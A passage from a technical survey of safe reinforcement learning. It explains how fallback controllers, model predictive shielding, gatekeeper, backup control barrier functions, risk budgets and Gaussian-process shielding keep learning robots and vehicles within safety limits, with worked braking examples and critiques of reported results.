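If the car's predicted deceleration could be off by 1 m/s², the second policy makes the brakes as weak as on the wet road, and the fallback needs 50 metres to stop. Once more data have reduced the possible error to 0.2 m/s², the fallback needs less than 42 metres. As the agent learns, the fallback can therefore wait longer before intervening.

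Their guarantee covers a limited number of steps. It requires that the true dynamics lie within the plausible range everywhere with high probability, that the worst-case cost decreases on average under some policy, and that training finds the best solution of the game. If the graded cost can be negative, later low costs can cancel out an earlier failure, so the designer has to lower the threshold on the total cost.

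They tested the method on two simulated tasks, with 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each. In the first, an aircraft's pitch angle started at $-0.2$ radians and was not allowed to exceed 0. Only the agent with the learned fallback had no violations, and its return was comparable to those of the three other methods. In the second, Half-Cheetah had to keep its average forward speed below 2. Neither the new method nor a competing model-based one had any violations, and the new method had a higher return. The aircraft is the more informative test, because Half-Cheetah stops when it does nothing, which brings its speed under the limit.

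The model was an ensemble of five neural networks, and the experiment did not establish that the true dynamics always lay within its error bounds. The agent started without a model, so it collected data with a random policy for ten episodes. This happened to be safe from the chosen starting states but would be unsafe on many real machines.

### Where the failures come from

These ten episodes illustrate the main objection to learning a fallback, which is that an agent cannot estimate an action's risk from experience if it has never failed. After $n$ attempts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk is about $3/n$, so showing that an action fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If the action is more dangerous than that, the agent is likely to fail during those attempts.

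A working fallback makes the critic harder to train because it prevents the failures that the critic would learn from. Recovery RL keeps the violations it has recorded in the critic's training data throughout training, so the critic can still learn from earlier failures.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) accept the general objection, pointing out that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about the dynamics. There are three ways to supply the missing knowledge, and with each of them the agent no longer learns entirely from scratch.

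One option is to let the agent fail in a simulator. This damages no equipment, but somebody has to build the simulator or fit it to data, and the simulator's errors carry over to the fallback. For the soft limb, these errors required a very cautious threshold.

Another option is to record failures under controlled conditions, as Thananjeyan and colleagues did. A low-speed collision may be acceptable where an uncontrolled one is not. But the data have to cover the ways the agent might fail later. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) warns that treating failures and successful runs in the same way can make a navigation policy either too cautious or unsafe. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) also prepares its recovery policy before online training, and predicts future failures with a learned world model instead of a single risk estimate.

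*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) goes further and does not let the fallback learn online at all, because a fallback acts close to failure, where exploratory movements are most likely to cause damage. Instead, a person steers the robot by remote control from near-failures back to safer positions, and the fallback learns from these recordings. It is trained to keep the estimated risk low while staying close to what the person did, so that it does not rely on untried actions. Human demonstrations of failures provide data for the safety critic, which also estimates its own uncertainty. The fallback takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high.

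Shithil and Liu tested this method on two simulated manipulation tasks and on a real robot arm that learned to insert a USB plug. It reduced unsafe events by 13.4% to 57.1% compared with earlier recovery-based methods and had the highest final success rate. At the lower end of that range, most of the unsafe events remained, and Shithil and Liu state that they do not guarantee zero violations.

The remaining option is to start cautiously. Vignola and colleagues assume that the designer has a rough model, a bound on its error, and at least one policy that satisfies the safety constraint with some margin under every model within that bound. The rough model can come from a simulator or earlier data. The agent starts with such a policy and samples many possible models of the dynamics. It then accepts a new policy only if the policy satisfies the constraint in all of them. As data accumulate, the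 sampled models become more alike and the agent can try more policies.

The proof needs enough samples for at least one to be close to the true dynamics, and this number can be enormous. If $d$ is the number of state variables, $B$ the bound on the model's error and $\delta$ the accepted probability that no sample is close enough, the required number is

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\big(1-e^{-d(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)}$$

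where $\phi$ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With $B=1$, $\phi=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, four state variables need 1,856 samples and ten need about 15 million. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer were enough in practice, and that the method explored safely both in simulation and on real robots. Their guarantee limits only the expected cost of each episode, so, as in any constrained Markov decision process with a limit above zero, it still allows occasional failures.

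## Deciding when the fallback takes over

A fallback that takes over too late cannot prevent the failure, and one that takes over too early keeps the agent from its task. With a model of the dynamics, the switching rule can find out by simulation whether there is still time. Before every decision, it goes through these steps:

1. Predict the path the system will follow until the next decision if it executes the task policy's action.
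2. From the end of that path, simulate the fallback policy for at most the recovery horizon.
3. If the whole path stays within the permitted states and ends in the safe set, accept the action. Otherwise, let the fallback policy act until the next decision.

The car driving towards a wall at 20 m/s, which needs 40 metres to stop, now makes a decision every 0.5 s. Its task policy always proposes holding the speed. At 55 metres from the wall, the proposal would take the car to 45 metres, where it could still stop with five metres to spare, so the rule accepts it. At 45 metres, the same proposal would take the car to 35 metres, too close to stop in time. The rule therefore hands over to the fallback, which brakes at once and stops the car five metres from the wall.

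Whether the fallback takes over depends on the proposed action as well as the state. At 55 metres, the rule would also accept an acceleration of 2 m/s², because the car would then have 44.75 metres left and need 44.1 to stop. It would reject 3 m/s², because the car would have only 44.6 metres left and need 46.2. At 45 metres, it would accept braking at 4 m/s² instead of the full 5, so a task policy that slows down by itself keeps control.

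The rule repeats the test at every decision, even while the fallback is acting. The task policy regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes, whether or not the system has reached the safe set.

### Why a fallback always remains available

If the model is exact and the system starts in a recoverable state, it is also in a recoverable state at every later decision. The induction from the first section covers the actions that the rule accepts, since the test checks where they lead. It remains to show that the fallback's action also leads to a recoverable state.

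Since the current state is recoverable, the fallback can reach the safe set in $k$ steps without leaving the permitted states, where $k$ is at most the recovery horizon. If $k$ is at least 1, the fallback needs only $k-1$ steps from the next state. If $k$ is 0, the system is already in the safe set, and the fallback keeps it there. So the next state is recoverable in both cases.

Because of the case $k=0$, the simulation must end in the safe set, not just in any permitted state. A one-second simulation checked only for collisions would show none for the car at 35 metres, even though the car can no longer avoid one. A simulation that ends in the safe set needs to cover only a few seconds, because the fallback can keep the system there indefinitely.

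The proof assumes the system starts in a recoverable state. Bastani makes the stricter assumption that it starts in the safe set, which is often easy to arrange, for example by starting with the car parked.

The rule also assumes an exact model, which includes the movements of any obstacles. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the rule still lets the task policy hold its speed at 55 metres, because it assumes 5 m/s². Half a second later, the car needs 50 metres to stop and has only 45, so it hits the wall at about 6.3 m/s even with the fallback braking fully. If the designer had assumed 4 m/s², the rule would have stopped the task policy from holding its speed closer than 60 metres, and the guarantee would also cover better brakes.

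An agent that explores with random actions must draw an action first and then test that same action, because testing a different draw would not show whether the executed action is safe. The test must also finish before the next decision is due. Bastani points out that if time runs out, the rule can reject the action because the fallback is still available.

### Model predictive shielding

Bastani calls this test model predictive shielding (MPS). Its main advantage over computing all recoverable states in advance is that it checks only the state the system is about to enter. With a recovery horizon of $N$ steps, a decision takes at most about $N+1$ simulated steps. Adding state variables makes each simulated step slower but does not multiply the work as it does on a grid. MPS can also handle a street nobody analysed beforehand, if the car's sensors detect the obstacles accurately.

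Of the two parts of Bastani's fallback, only the linear controller needs a proof. The recovery policy that brings the system to it can be an unverified neural network, because the test simulates it every time before relying on it. If it is bad at its job, the rule rejects more actions, but the system stays safe. Bastani trained it in simulation from states that the task policy had reached at random times, with a reward for getting close to an equilibrium. (A later variant, dynamic model predictive shielding, also takes the task's reward into account when it chooses how to recover.)

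He tested the method on a simulated cart-pole. The goal was to move the cart to the right at a speed of 0.1 while its pole leaned no more than 0.15 radians. Both neural networks were trained on runs of 200 steps, and the recovery horizon was 100 steps. In 100 test runs of the same length, the task policy never broke the limit even without protection, so MPS only reduced the reward, because the protected cart did not travel as far.

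Bastani also extended the runs to 1,000 steps without retraining either network. The unprotected task policy still covered a good distance, but its safety probability fell to essentially zero, while with MPS it stayed at 100%. Bastani defines this figure as the share of visited states that are safe, but it presumably refers to whole runs, since the share could hardly be near zero if the first 200 steps were safe. The experiment shows that a policy can look perfectly safe in the conditions it trained for and fail soon afterwards. It does not test the assumption that the model is exact, because the rule used the same dynamics as the simulated cart.

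### Searching for a later switch

MPS checks only the plan of following the task policy for one step and then switching to the fallback. Sometimes switching later would be safer. For example, a level crossing might begin 45 metres ahead of the car and end 60 metres ahead. Cars may drive across it but not stop on it, so the safe set contains only standstill outside the crossing. If the car holds 20 m/s for one more step and then brakes, it stops 50 metres ahead, on the tracks. MPS therefore brakes now. If the car held its speed for 1.5 s and then braked, it would stop 70 metres ahead, beyond the crossing.

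With MPS, a car that holds its speed never gets across. Each accepted step would move its stopping point forward by 10 metres, but the crossing is 15 metres wide, so the stopping point would have to land inside the crossing before it could reach the other side.

The gatekeeper method looks for such later switches. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) describes it as a search over a single number, the switching time $T_S$. The method simulates the task policy until $T_S$ and the fallback after that. A plan is valid if it stays within the permitted states and ends in the safe set. The method commits to the best valid plan, usually the one with the latest switch, and searches again at the next update. If it finds no valid plan, the system continues with the plan it already has.

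On the way to the crossing, the car passes through states where braking immediately would leave it on the tracks. It is safe in those states only because it is following a plan that leads out of them. The induction in the safety proof is therefore now about plans. The system starts with a valid plan, and at every update it either continues with that plan or replaces it with another valid one.

This makes gatekeeper more demanding for a learning agent than MPS, which needs only the task policy's next action. A gatekeeper plan that relies on the task policy for six seconds is valid only if the system executes those six seconds as simulated. If the agent explores at random or updates its policy during that time, its actions will differ from the plan. The system then has to execute the stored actions or test the new ones before departing from the plan.

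Agrawal and Panagou also bound how much performance the method gives up. Each plan receives a penalty for how far it departs from the task policy. The penalty is never negative, and it is zero until the switch. Since the best safe plan has a penalty of at least zero, the loss cannot exceed the penalty that the chosen plan incurs after the switch. If the penalty counts seconds of deviation, a ten-second plan that switches after six seconds is at most four seconds worse than the best plan. The system can calculate this bound while it operates. In a formation-flight problem with several aircraft, Agrawal and Panagou report near-optimal solutions in 1% of the time that a standard optimisation program needed.

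### Altering the action instead of replacing it

Full braking is a drastic correction if slightly gentler driving would have been enough. A backup control barrier function (backup CBF) uses the simulated fallback only to measure how much margin is left, and then changes the task policy's action as little as possible. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, define the margin of a state $x$ as

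$$h(x) = \min\Big\{\min_{0\le\tau\le T} g\big(\varphi_\tau(x)\big),\ g_S\big(\varphi_T(x)\big)\Big\}$$

where $\varphi_\tau(x)$ is the state that the fallback would reach from $x$ after time $\tau$, and $T$ is the recovery horizon. The function $g$ is negative in forbidden states, and $g_S$ is negative outside the safe set. The margin is therefore negative if the fallback would violate a constraint on the way or fail to arrive in time. For the car, this is the same margin as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, $x - v^2/2b$.

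At every moment, the method solves a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_u\ \|u - u_{\text{task}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) + \alpha\big(h(x)\big) \ge 0$$

Here $u_{\text{task}}$ is the proposed action, $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes under action $u$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The action may reduce the margin quickly while the margin is large, but the permitted rate of decrease approaches zero as the margin does, so the margin never becomes negative. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, the problem is a quadratic program, which can be solved quickly.

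For the car at 20 m/s with acceleration $a$, the margin changes at a rate of $-20-4a$ metres per second. With $\alpha(h)=h$, the two methods respond as follows when the task policy proposes holding the speed:

| Distance to the wall | Margin | MPS, deciding every 0.5 s | Backup CBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 m | hold speed | hold speed |
| 55 m | 15 m | hold speed | brake at 1.25 m/s² |
| 45 m | 5 m | brake at 5 m/s² | brake at 3.75 m/s² |
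| 41 m | 1 m | brake at 5 m/s² | brake at 4.75 m/s² |

The backup CBF intervenes earlier but more gently. With $\alpha(h)=2h$, it would not intervene until 50 metres and would have to brake harder soon afterwards.

The problem has a solution as long as the margin is not negative, because the fallback's own action satisfies the constraint. Under that action, if the system behaves as simulated, the predicted path stays the same and the margins along it do not shrink. This guarantee would not hold if the margin were only the distance to the wall. That distance changes at the rate $-v$ whatever the acceleration, so the constraint would not make the program brake, and a car that reaches the wall at speed cannot avoid hitting it.

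The method needs the derivative of the fallback's whole path with respect to the present state, which adds computation and requires smooth dynamics. In practice, a program checks the constraint at only a finite number of points along the path, so the designer has to bound the error between them. Chen and colleagues compared the sets of states that the method can protect with those from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and sum-of-squares programming. For many practical problems, a good fallback came close to protecting the largest possible set.

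### How often each method intervenes

Kim and colleagues compare these methods by the states in which each leaves the task policy's action unchanged. Whenever MPS leaves the action unchanged, gatekeeper does too, because its search includes switching after one step and so finds a valid plan if that switch is valid. The reverse does not hold, as the level crossing shows. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for backup CBFs, except at the boundary of the set of states in which the backup CBF is inactive.

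The theorem is about single states. It does not determine how often each method intervenes over a whole run, because different decisions lead to different states. Kim and colleagues therefore also ran simulations. In the first task, a robot has to travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback drives the robot into a pocket in the side wall and keeps it there. In the second task, a car drives along a clear motorway lane, and the fallback changes to an empty lane farther over, with a moving vehicle in the lane between. The figures are averages of five simulated trials with random starting conditions:

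| | gatekeeper | MPS | Backup CBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: steps with the task action unchanged | 87.5% | 55.3% | 28.8% |
| Hallway: robot reached the goal | yes | no | no |
| Hallway: average computing time | 10.86 ms | 1.31 ms | 10.33 ms |
| Motorway: steps with the task action unchanged | 100% | 67.5% | 60.8% |

With MPS and the backup CBF, the robot in the hallway went back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it waited in the pocket for the first pass, then set off once the simulation showed that a later switch to the fallback would be valid. On the motorway, the car only had to continue straight ahead, and all three methods completed the task. But MPS and the backup CBF changed lanes unnecessarily, because they checked whether the lane change would be safe rather than whether driving on would be.

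Evaluating gatekeeper's candidate plans in parallel cut its computing time in the hallway to 1.30 ms, so the longer search need not be slow. But the comparison used only five trials per task, and both tasks are ones where switching later helps. For the car and the wall, gatekeeper would make the same decisions as MPS, because if braking after one step is too late, so is braking after two. Panagou also co-authored both this comparison and gatekeeper.

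The task policies were conventional controllers, whose actions a simulation can predict exactly. In the hallway, gatekeeper simulated the task policy for up to 10 seconds and then the fallback for 12, so it needed a prediction of the obstacle's position up to 22 seconds ahead. Kim and colleagues note that all three methods depend on the quality of the model and of the fallback. They also note that gatekeeper behaves almost like MPS when the search horizon is short or the grid of switching times is coarse.

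### Random dynamics and the risk budget

When the dynamics are random, one successful simulation is weak evidence that an action is safe, because the same action may lead to a failure the next time. The rule can instead accept an action if a safety critic's estimate of the risk of taking it and then following the fallback is below a threshold.

The robot at the edge of the table shows why a fixed threshold is not enough. Going back has a 12.5% risk of a fall, and waiting once before going back has a risk of 16.9%. A threshold of 15% accepts "back" and rejects "wait". A threshold of 20% accepts both. If the task policy then proposes waiting every time, the rule accepts it every time, and the robot is certain to fall eventually. Each decision is correct by itself, because the fallback could still save the robot with a probability of 83.1%, but the fallback never gets to act. (With a threshold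 of 10%, the rule would reject both actions, even though "back" is the best one available. Advantage-based intervention avoids this by comparing the action's risk with the fallback's own.)

Goodall and Belardinelli solve the problem with a risk budget. They give each step $t$ its own threshold $\epsilon_t$ and choose the thresholds to sum to at most the total acceptable risk $\epsilon$. For an episode of $T$ steps, $\epsilon_t = \epsilon/T$ works. For a task without an end, the thresholds must shrink fast enough that their infinite sum does not exceed $\epsilon$.

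To see why this limits the total risk, we can attribute each failure to the last action that the rule accepted before it. If that action was at step $t$, the fallback was in control from then until the failure, so the run went exactly as it would have if the fallback had taken over permanently after that action. The test showed that the probability of a failure in that case is below $\epsilon_t$, so the failures attributed to step $t$ have a total probability of at most $\epsilon_t$.

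Some failures occur before the rule has accepted any action at all. The fallback was then in control from the start, so these failures have at most the probability $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ with which the fallback fails from the starting state. Adding everything up gives

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \sum_t \epsilon_t$$

The argument holds even if some states along the way are high-risk. By bad luck, the fallback can end up in a state with a 60% risk of failure. The rule will then reject any action that is too risky, and the fallback continues. The risk calculated for the step that led there already included this possibility.

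Goodall and Belardinelli require the starting risk to be below $\epsilon$ and the thresholds to add up to at most $\epsilon$, so the total risk can be almost $2\epsilon$. For example, a machine may have a 1% risk of failing when switched on, whatever it does next. If it survives and then uses up a budget of another 1%, it fails in nearly 2% of runs. A designer who wants a total risk of at most $\epsilon$ should subtract the starting risk from $\epsilon$ before dividing the rest among the thresholds. The starting risk is zero if the machine starts in a safe set that it cannot leave under the fallback.

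Dividing the budget equally is also more cautious than necessary. Steps at which the fallback acts use none of the budget, so the rule could save their share for later steps. If the risk of an accepted action is known, the rule could subtract that risk from the budget instead of the full threshold. With either change, the bound still holds as long as the amounts subtracted in every possible run add up to no more than the budget.

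For their shielding method with Gaussian processes, Goodall also adds up the tolerances of the individual steps. The length of the recovery horizon affects how often the rule intervenes but not the bound, because a fallback that arrives too late counts as having failed.

### What a small risk costs to verify

Suppose that an episode has 1,000 steps and the designer accepts a total failure probability of 0.01, with a starting state that carries no risk. Each step then gets

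$$\epsilon_t = \frac{0.01}{1000} = 10^{-5}$$

If the designer mistakenly used 0.01 as the threshold for each step of a 1,000-step run, the bound would be 10, which is meaningless for a probability. If every accepted action carried an independent 1% risk of failure, only about one run in 23,000 would finish without one.

A critic trained on a few thousand failures cannot reliably estimate a risk as small as $10^{-5}$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, Li and Xu, 2021) uses simulations instead. Before each decision, the method simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback's recovery $K$ times, with new random disturbances each time. It accepts the action only if every simulation reaches the safe set without a violation.

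If the true risk is above $\epsilon$, the probability that all $K$ simulations succeed is less than $(1-\epsilon)^K$. To keep this chance of a mistake below $\delta$, the method needs

$$K \ge \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\epsilon)\big)}$$

With $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ and $\delta=0.05$, each decision requires about 300,000 simulations without a failure to reach 95% confidence. With a recovery horizon of 100 steps, that is up to 30 million simulated steps before the system may act.

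The 95% applies only to that one decision. Over 1,000 decisions, the chances of a mistake add up too, so Bastani and colleagues divide $\delta$ over the steps in the same way as $\epsilon$. For 95% confidence in the whole episode, each decision gets $\delta = 0.00005$ and needs about 990,000 simulations. For tasks without an end, they shrink both shares in proportion to $1/(t+1)^2$. With the same totals, the thousandth decision would need almost three billion simulations. They expect people to use constant values in practice, which guarantees a level of safety for each step but not for an unlimited run.

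Requiring zero failures also rejects many good actions. An action with a risk of $10^{-6}$, a tenth of the threshold, has about a 26% chance of being rejected with 300,000 simulations and a 63% chance with 990,000. The task policy therefore reliably keeps control only where the true risk is far below the threshold.

All these simulations use a model of the machine. Bastani and colleagues assume that the disturbances are independent from step to step, never exceed a known size and come from a known distribution. For an event that happens once in 100,000 attempts, the result depends on the rarest disturbances in that distribution, which engineers have observed least. If the distribution is wrong about those disturbances, more simulations cannot correct the error.

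A designer who knows more about the system can reach such low risk levels with less computation. With a table of transition probabilities, value iteration calculates the risk without any sampling. If the disturbances are bounded, the designer can base the rule on the worst one. Analytic uncertainty sets replace the individual simulations with one region that contains the next states with a known probability. Bastani and colleagues report that their method is already more than 100 times faster than an earlier sampling method at the same level of confidence.

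### Switching on the task policy's own values

*A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that needs no model or safety critic at run time. The rule uses the value function learned for the task policy's reward and treats a rising value as a sign of progress.

The wrapper stores its highest benchmark value so far, $v^\dagger$. If the value of the current state exceeds $v^\dagger$ by at least a small amount $\nu$, the task policy acts and the new value becomes the benchmark. If not, the task policy still acts with probability $\lambda^t p_{\text{relax}}$, which shrinks over time because $\lambda$ is below 1. Otherwise, the fallback acts.

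The system is guaranteed to eventually reach a goal region with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, provided that the fallback would do so from every state. The proof shows that the task policy can act only a finite number of times. If the value starts at $-5$ and cannot exceed 0, the system can set at most 500 new benchmarks with $\nu=0.01$. The number of random acceptances is also finite, because their probabilities have a finite sum. After the task policy's last action, the fallback stays in control and brings the system to the goal.

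Unlike the others, this guarantee allows the system to pass through forbidden states on the way to the goal. It also assumes that the fallback can recover from anything the task policy does, which is false for the car at 35 metres. The assumption suits a pendulum, which a controller can swing up again from any position, but not a machine that can break. Under stronger assumptions, Bolychev and colleagues also bound how far the system can stray from its goal, but states within that bound may still be forbidden.

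They tested the wrapper on a pendulum and a cart that has to swing up its pole, running 30 trials from random starting states for each setting. With $p_{\text{relax}}=0$, the system reached the goal in every trial and earned more reward than the fallback alone, even when the task policy had barely been trained. With 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10% at 95% confidence.

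With $p_{\text{relax}}=0.95$, the reward stayed close to that of the unprotected task policy, but early in training the system sometimes missed the goal. Bolychev and colleagues explain that the guarantee can take longer to apply than an episode lasts. With their setting of $\lambda=0.9999$, after 1,000 steps (the length of the cart's test episodes) the task policy still has an 86% chance of acting when its value is not improving, so the fallback that the guarantee depends on has hardly begun to take over.

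## Extending a certified controller with learned parts

A linear controller with a small certified safe set can keep a machine from failing, but sometimes only by keeping it from doing its task, as with the hopping robot that only stood. A designer can add learned parts to make more states recoverable without enlarging the safe set. One option is to learn the dynamics around the safe set, so that the switching rule can predict from farther away whether the linear controller would bring the system back. Another is to learn a policy that leads the system into the safe set, where the linear controller takes over.

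### Why the learned policy needs no certificate

A learned policy that leads into the safe set needs no proof because, as with Bastani's recovery policy, the switching rule simulates the policy's path before every decision. Bad training makes fewer states recoverable, but it cannot make the rule accept an unrecoverable one. Only the controller inside the safe set needs a proof, because it has to work for longer than any simulation can run.

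Suppose a neural network has learned to brake a car, but in some states it accelerates by mistake. When the task policy proposes an action that leads to such a state, the simulated car crashes and the rule rejects the action. The network then brakes from the current state, along a path the rule has already checked.

This check works only if the network acts in reality as it did in the simulation. If it adds random actions or is retrained during a recovery, the checked path no longer predicts what it will do. A designer can update the network between episodes, or keep using the old copy until the new one passes the test from the current state.

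The model must also be accurate. The network usually trains in the same model that the rule uses for its test, so the test cannot reveal the model's errors. If the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, the network learns to brake late, and braking late passes the test. Training can make this problem worse because it favours manoeuvres that succeed in the simulator, including any that succeed only there.

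### Planning for a range of models

An agent with an inexact model can plan for a range of possible dynamics. *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) presents SHERPA, an algorithm that uses interval estimates of the dynamics and searches for "backups", which are temporary safety functions for the agent's current situation. The designer doesn't have to supply a safety function for the whole state space, but the agent needs some ability to perceive that a fatal state is near.

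The interval of the car's possible positions grows as it brakes. If the car starts at 20 m/s and its brakes slow it by between 4 and 5 m/s every second, it travels between 17.5 and 18 metres in the first second, between 30 and 32 metres in the first two seconds, and between 40 and 50 metres before it stops. A backup is reliable only if every position in these intervals is permitted.

SHERPA avoided the dangerous states in a simplified quadrotor simulation, but it was not sufficient for systems with more complex dynamics. Mannucci and colleagues therefore developed a second version, OptiSHERPA, which also uses safety metrics. They tested it in a simulation of aircraft altitude control.

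An agent can also reduce its uncertainty about the dynamics while it explores. In his doctoral thesis, Berkenkamp (2019) showed theoretically that an agent with a learned model can learn safely if it explores only states from which it has a safe backup strategy.

### Learning the dynamics with Gaussian processes

Goodall and Belardinelli combine this idea with the LQR fallback $u = u_{eq} - K(x - x_{eq})$. The agent starts with the fallback and its safe set, and learns how the system moves using Gaussian processes, which estimate a function from examples and give a standard deviation with each prediction. Each state variable has its own process, which takes the present state and action as its input $q$ and predicts the change in that variable over the next step.

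The method assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs. It measures similarity with a kernel, in its simplest form

$$k(q,q') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|q-q'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\Big)$$

where the length scale $\ell$ sets how far an example's influence reaches and $\alpha$ is the typical size of the function. Let $y$ be the list of observed changes, $G$ the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of examples, $k_*$ the list of kernel values between the new input and each example, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. The prediction $m$ and its variance $s^2$ are

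$$m(q) = k_*^\top (G + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad s^2(q) = \alpha^2 - k_*^\top (G + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

With a single noise-free example, the standard deviation is 10% of $\alpha$ at a distance of $0.1\ell$ from that example, 80% at $\ell$ and 99% at $2\ell$. Far from all examples, the model predicts no change, with a standard deviation of $\alpha$. The switching rule can therefore detect unfamiliar states, provided that $\alpha$ and $\ell$ are about right.

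### Carrying the uncertainty forward

The test starts from the measured state, which is uncertain only because of sensor noise. The rule predicts one step with the task policy's action and then up to $N$ steps with the fallback. (The paper's definition of a recoverable state includes the proposed action, but the description of the algorithm mentions only the fallback. Without the proposed action, the test would not show whether that action is safe.)

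From the second step on, the input to the model is itself uncertain. The exact distribution of the next state is then no longer Gaussian and has no simple formula, but its mean and covariance do. The program continues with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, an approximation called moment matching. If $\mu_\Delta$ and $\Sigma_\Delta$ are the mean and covariance of the predicted change, the next state has

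$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \mu_\Delta, \qquad \Sigma_{t+1} = \Sigma_t + \Sigma_\Delta + C + C^\top$$

where $C$ is the covariance between the present state and the change.

The terms with $C$ account for the controller's effect. In the earlier example $x' = 1.2x + u$ with a gain of 0.794, the state changes by $-0.594x$ per step. If $x$ has variance 1, the change has variance 0.353, and $C$ is $-0.594$. The next state's variance is therefore $1 + 0.353 - 2(0.594) = 0.165$, so the controller shrinks the uncertainty. Without the terms with $C$, the computed variance would be 1.353, and the uncertainty would wrongly appear to grow at every step.

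These formulas require a fallback that is linear in the state. A linear controller stops being linear when the control input reaches its limit, which makes the calculation less reliable. On the cart-pole, this can happen within the permitted angles.

### From ellipsoids to a decision

For every predicted step, the rule draws an ellipsoid around the mean:

$$\mathcal{E}_t = \{\,x : (x-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} (x-\mu_t) \le z^2\,\}$$

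The radius $z$ is 3.82 standard deviations by default. The rule accepts the proposed action if every ellipsoid lies within the permitted states and the last one lies within the safe set.

If the $i$-th state variable must stay between $a_i$ and $b_i$, the condition is

$$a_i \le \mu_{t,i} - z\sqrt{\Sigma_{t,ii}} \quad\text{and}\quad \mu_{t,i} + z\sqrt{\Sigma_{t,ii}} \le b_i$$

For example, the cart-pole's angle must stay below 0.2095 radians. If the model predicts 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the ellipsoid reaches 0.188, which is within the limit. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the ellipsoid reaches 0.226 and the rule switches to the fallback, even though the predicted angle is still 0.15.

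A sloping limit $a^\top x \le b$ gives a similar condition, $a^\top\mu_t + z\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma_t a} \le b$. Goodall and Belardinelli get the same answer by solving a small optimisation problem. Such conditions cover safe sets with flat faces. For an obstacle, the program checks that the ellipsoid does not overlap it.

As data accumulate, the ellipsoids shrink and more actions pass. The last ellipsoid must fit inside the safe set, so a smaller safe set requires a more accurate model. But an agent whose actions the rule keeps rejecting collects little data outside the region where its fallback keeps it. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to collect informative data safely. Its agent sets out towards informative states on optimistic assumptions but is pessimistic about safety. It keeps learning about the dynamics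 even when uncertainty prevents it from reaching those states.

Ellipsoids take much less computation than sampling. Goodall and Belardinelli report that on the cart-pole, with 1,000 examples and a 100-step horizon, the ellipsoids took 6.5 seconds and 5,000 sampled paths took 116 seconds. Even with a 20-step horizon, the ellipsoids took 1.65 seconds, too slow to balance a real pole. The computation needed for the exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of examples, so doubling the examples multiplies it by eight. Approximations that summarise the data need less computation, but Goodall and Belardinelli still expect difficulties with more than about 20 state variables.

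### Ten simulated tasks

They compared the method with four others on ten tasks, with five training runs each. MPS and its later variant, dynamic MPS, received the exact dynamics and faced no disturbances or sensor noise. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, a form of Lagrangian relaxation, received no model and no fallback, and limit only the expected cost. The table gives average returns at the end of training for every task except the hopping robot:

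| Task | Gaussian process shielding | MPS | Dynamic MPS | CPO (safety probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cartpole | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 (1.000) |
| cartpole2 | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (0.980) |
| mountain_car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (0.995) |
| obstacle | 32.2 | 8.3 | 32.7 | 32.5 (1.000) |
| obstacle2 | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (0.939) |
| obstacle3 | 4.7 | −0.7 | 4.3 | 8.6 (0.900) |
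| obstacle4 | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (0.924) |
| road | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 (0.974) |
| road_2d | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 (0.969) |

The first three methods had a safety probability of 1.000 in all ten tasks. PPO-Lagrangian reached 1.000 in only one task, and its safety probability was zero in four, including the hopping robot.

These figures describe the end of training. Earlier, while the model was still poorly calibrated, the agent with Gaussian processes violated constraints. Like the agent of Curi and colleagues, it also started with data from random actions. This hardly matters for a simulated pole, but the operator of a real machine needs protection most in this early phase.

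The largest loss of reward was in cartpole2, where the cart has to move to the right as well as balance its pole. The fallback may explain part of this loss. Unlike Bastani's linear controller, which balances the pole wherever the cart is, this fallback also steers the cart back to the middle of the track. The farther the cart travels, the harder it is for the fallback to return to its safe set in time.

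Goodall and Belardinelli count seven tasks in which their method had the highest return of the perfectly safe methods, but two of these are ties. In four of the other five, its lead over the next best safe method is smaller than the uncertainty of the difference. The exception is road, where its return was 23.0 against 22.8. The results therefore show that the method can do about as well as MPS without the exact dynamics, if it has a suitable fallback, but not that it gets a higher return.

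In cartpole2, CPO achieved a return of 152 and failed in about 2% of runs. The Gaussian process method has a theoretical guarantee of at least 0.98 safety probability in the same task, which allows about the same failure rate. That method's observed safety was better than the guaranteed minimum, so the assumptions behind the guarantee are worth checking.

### What the guarantee assumes

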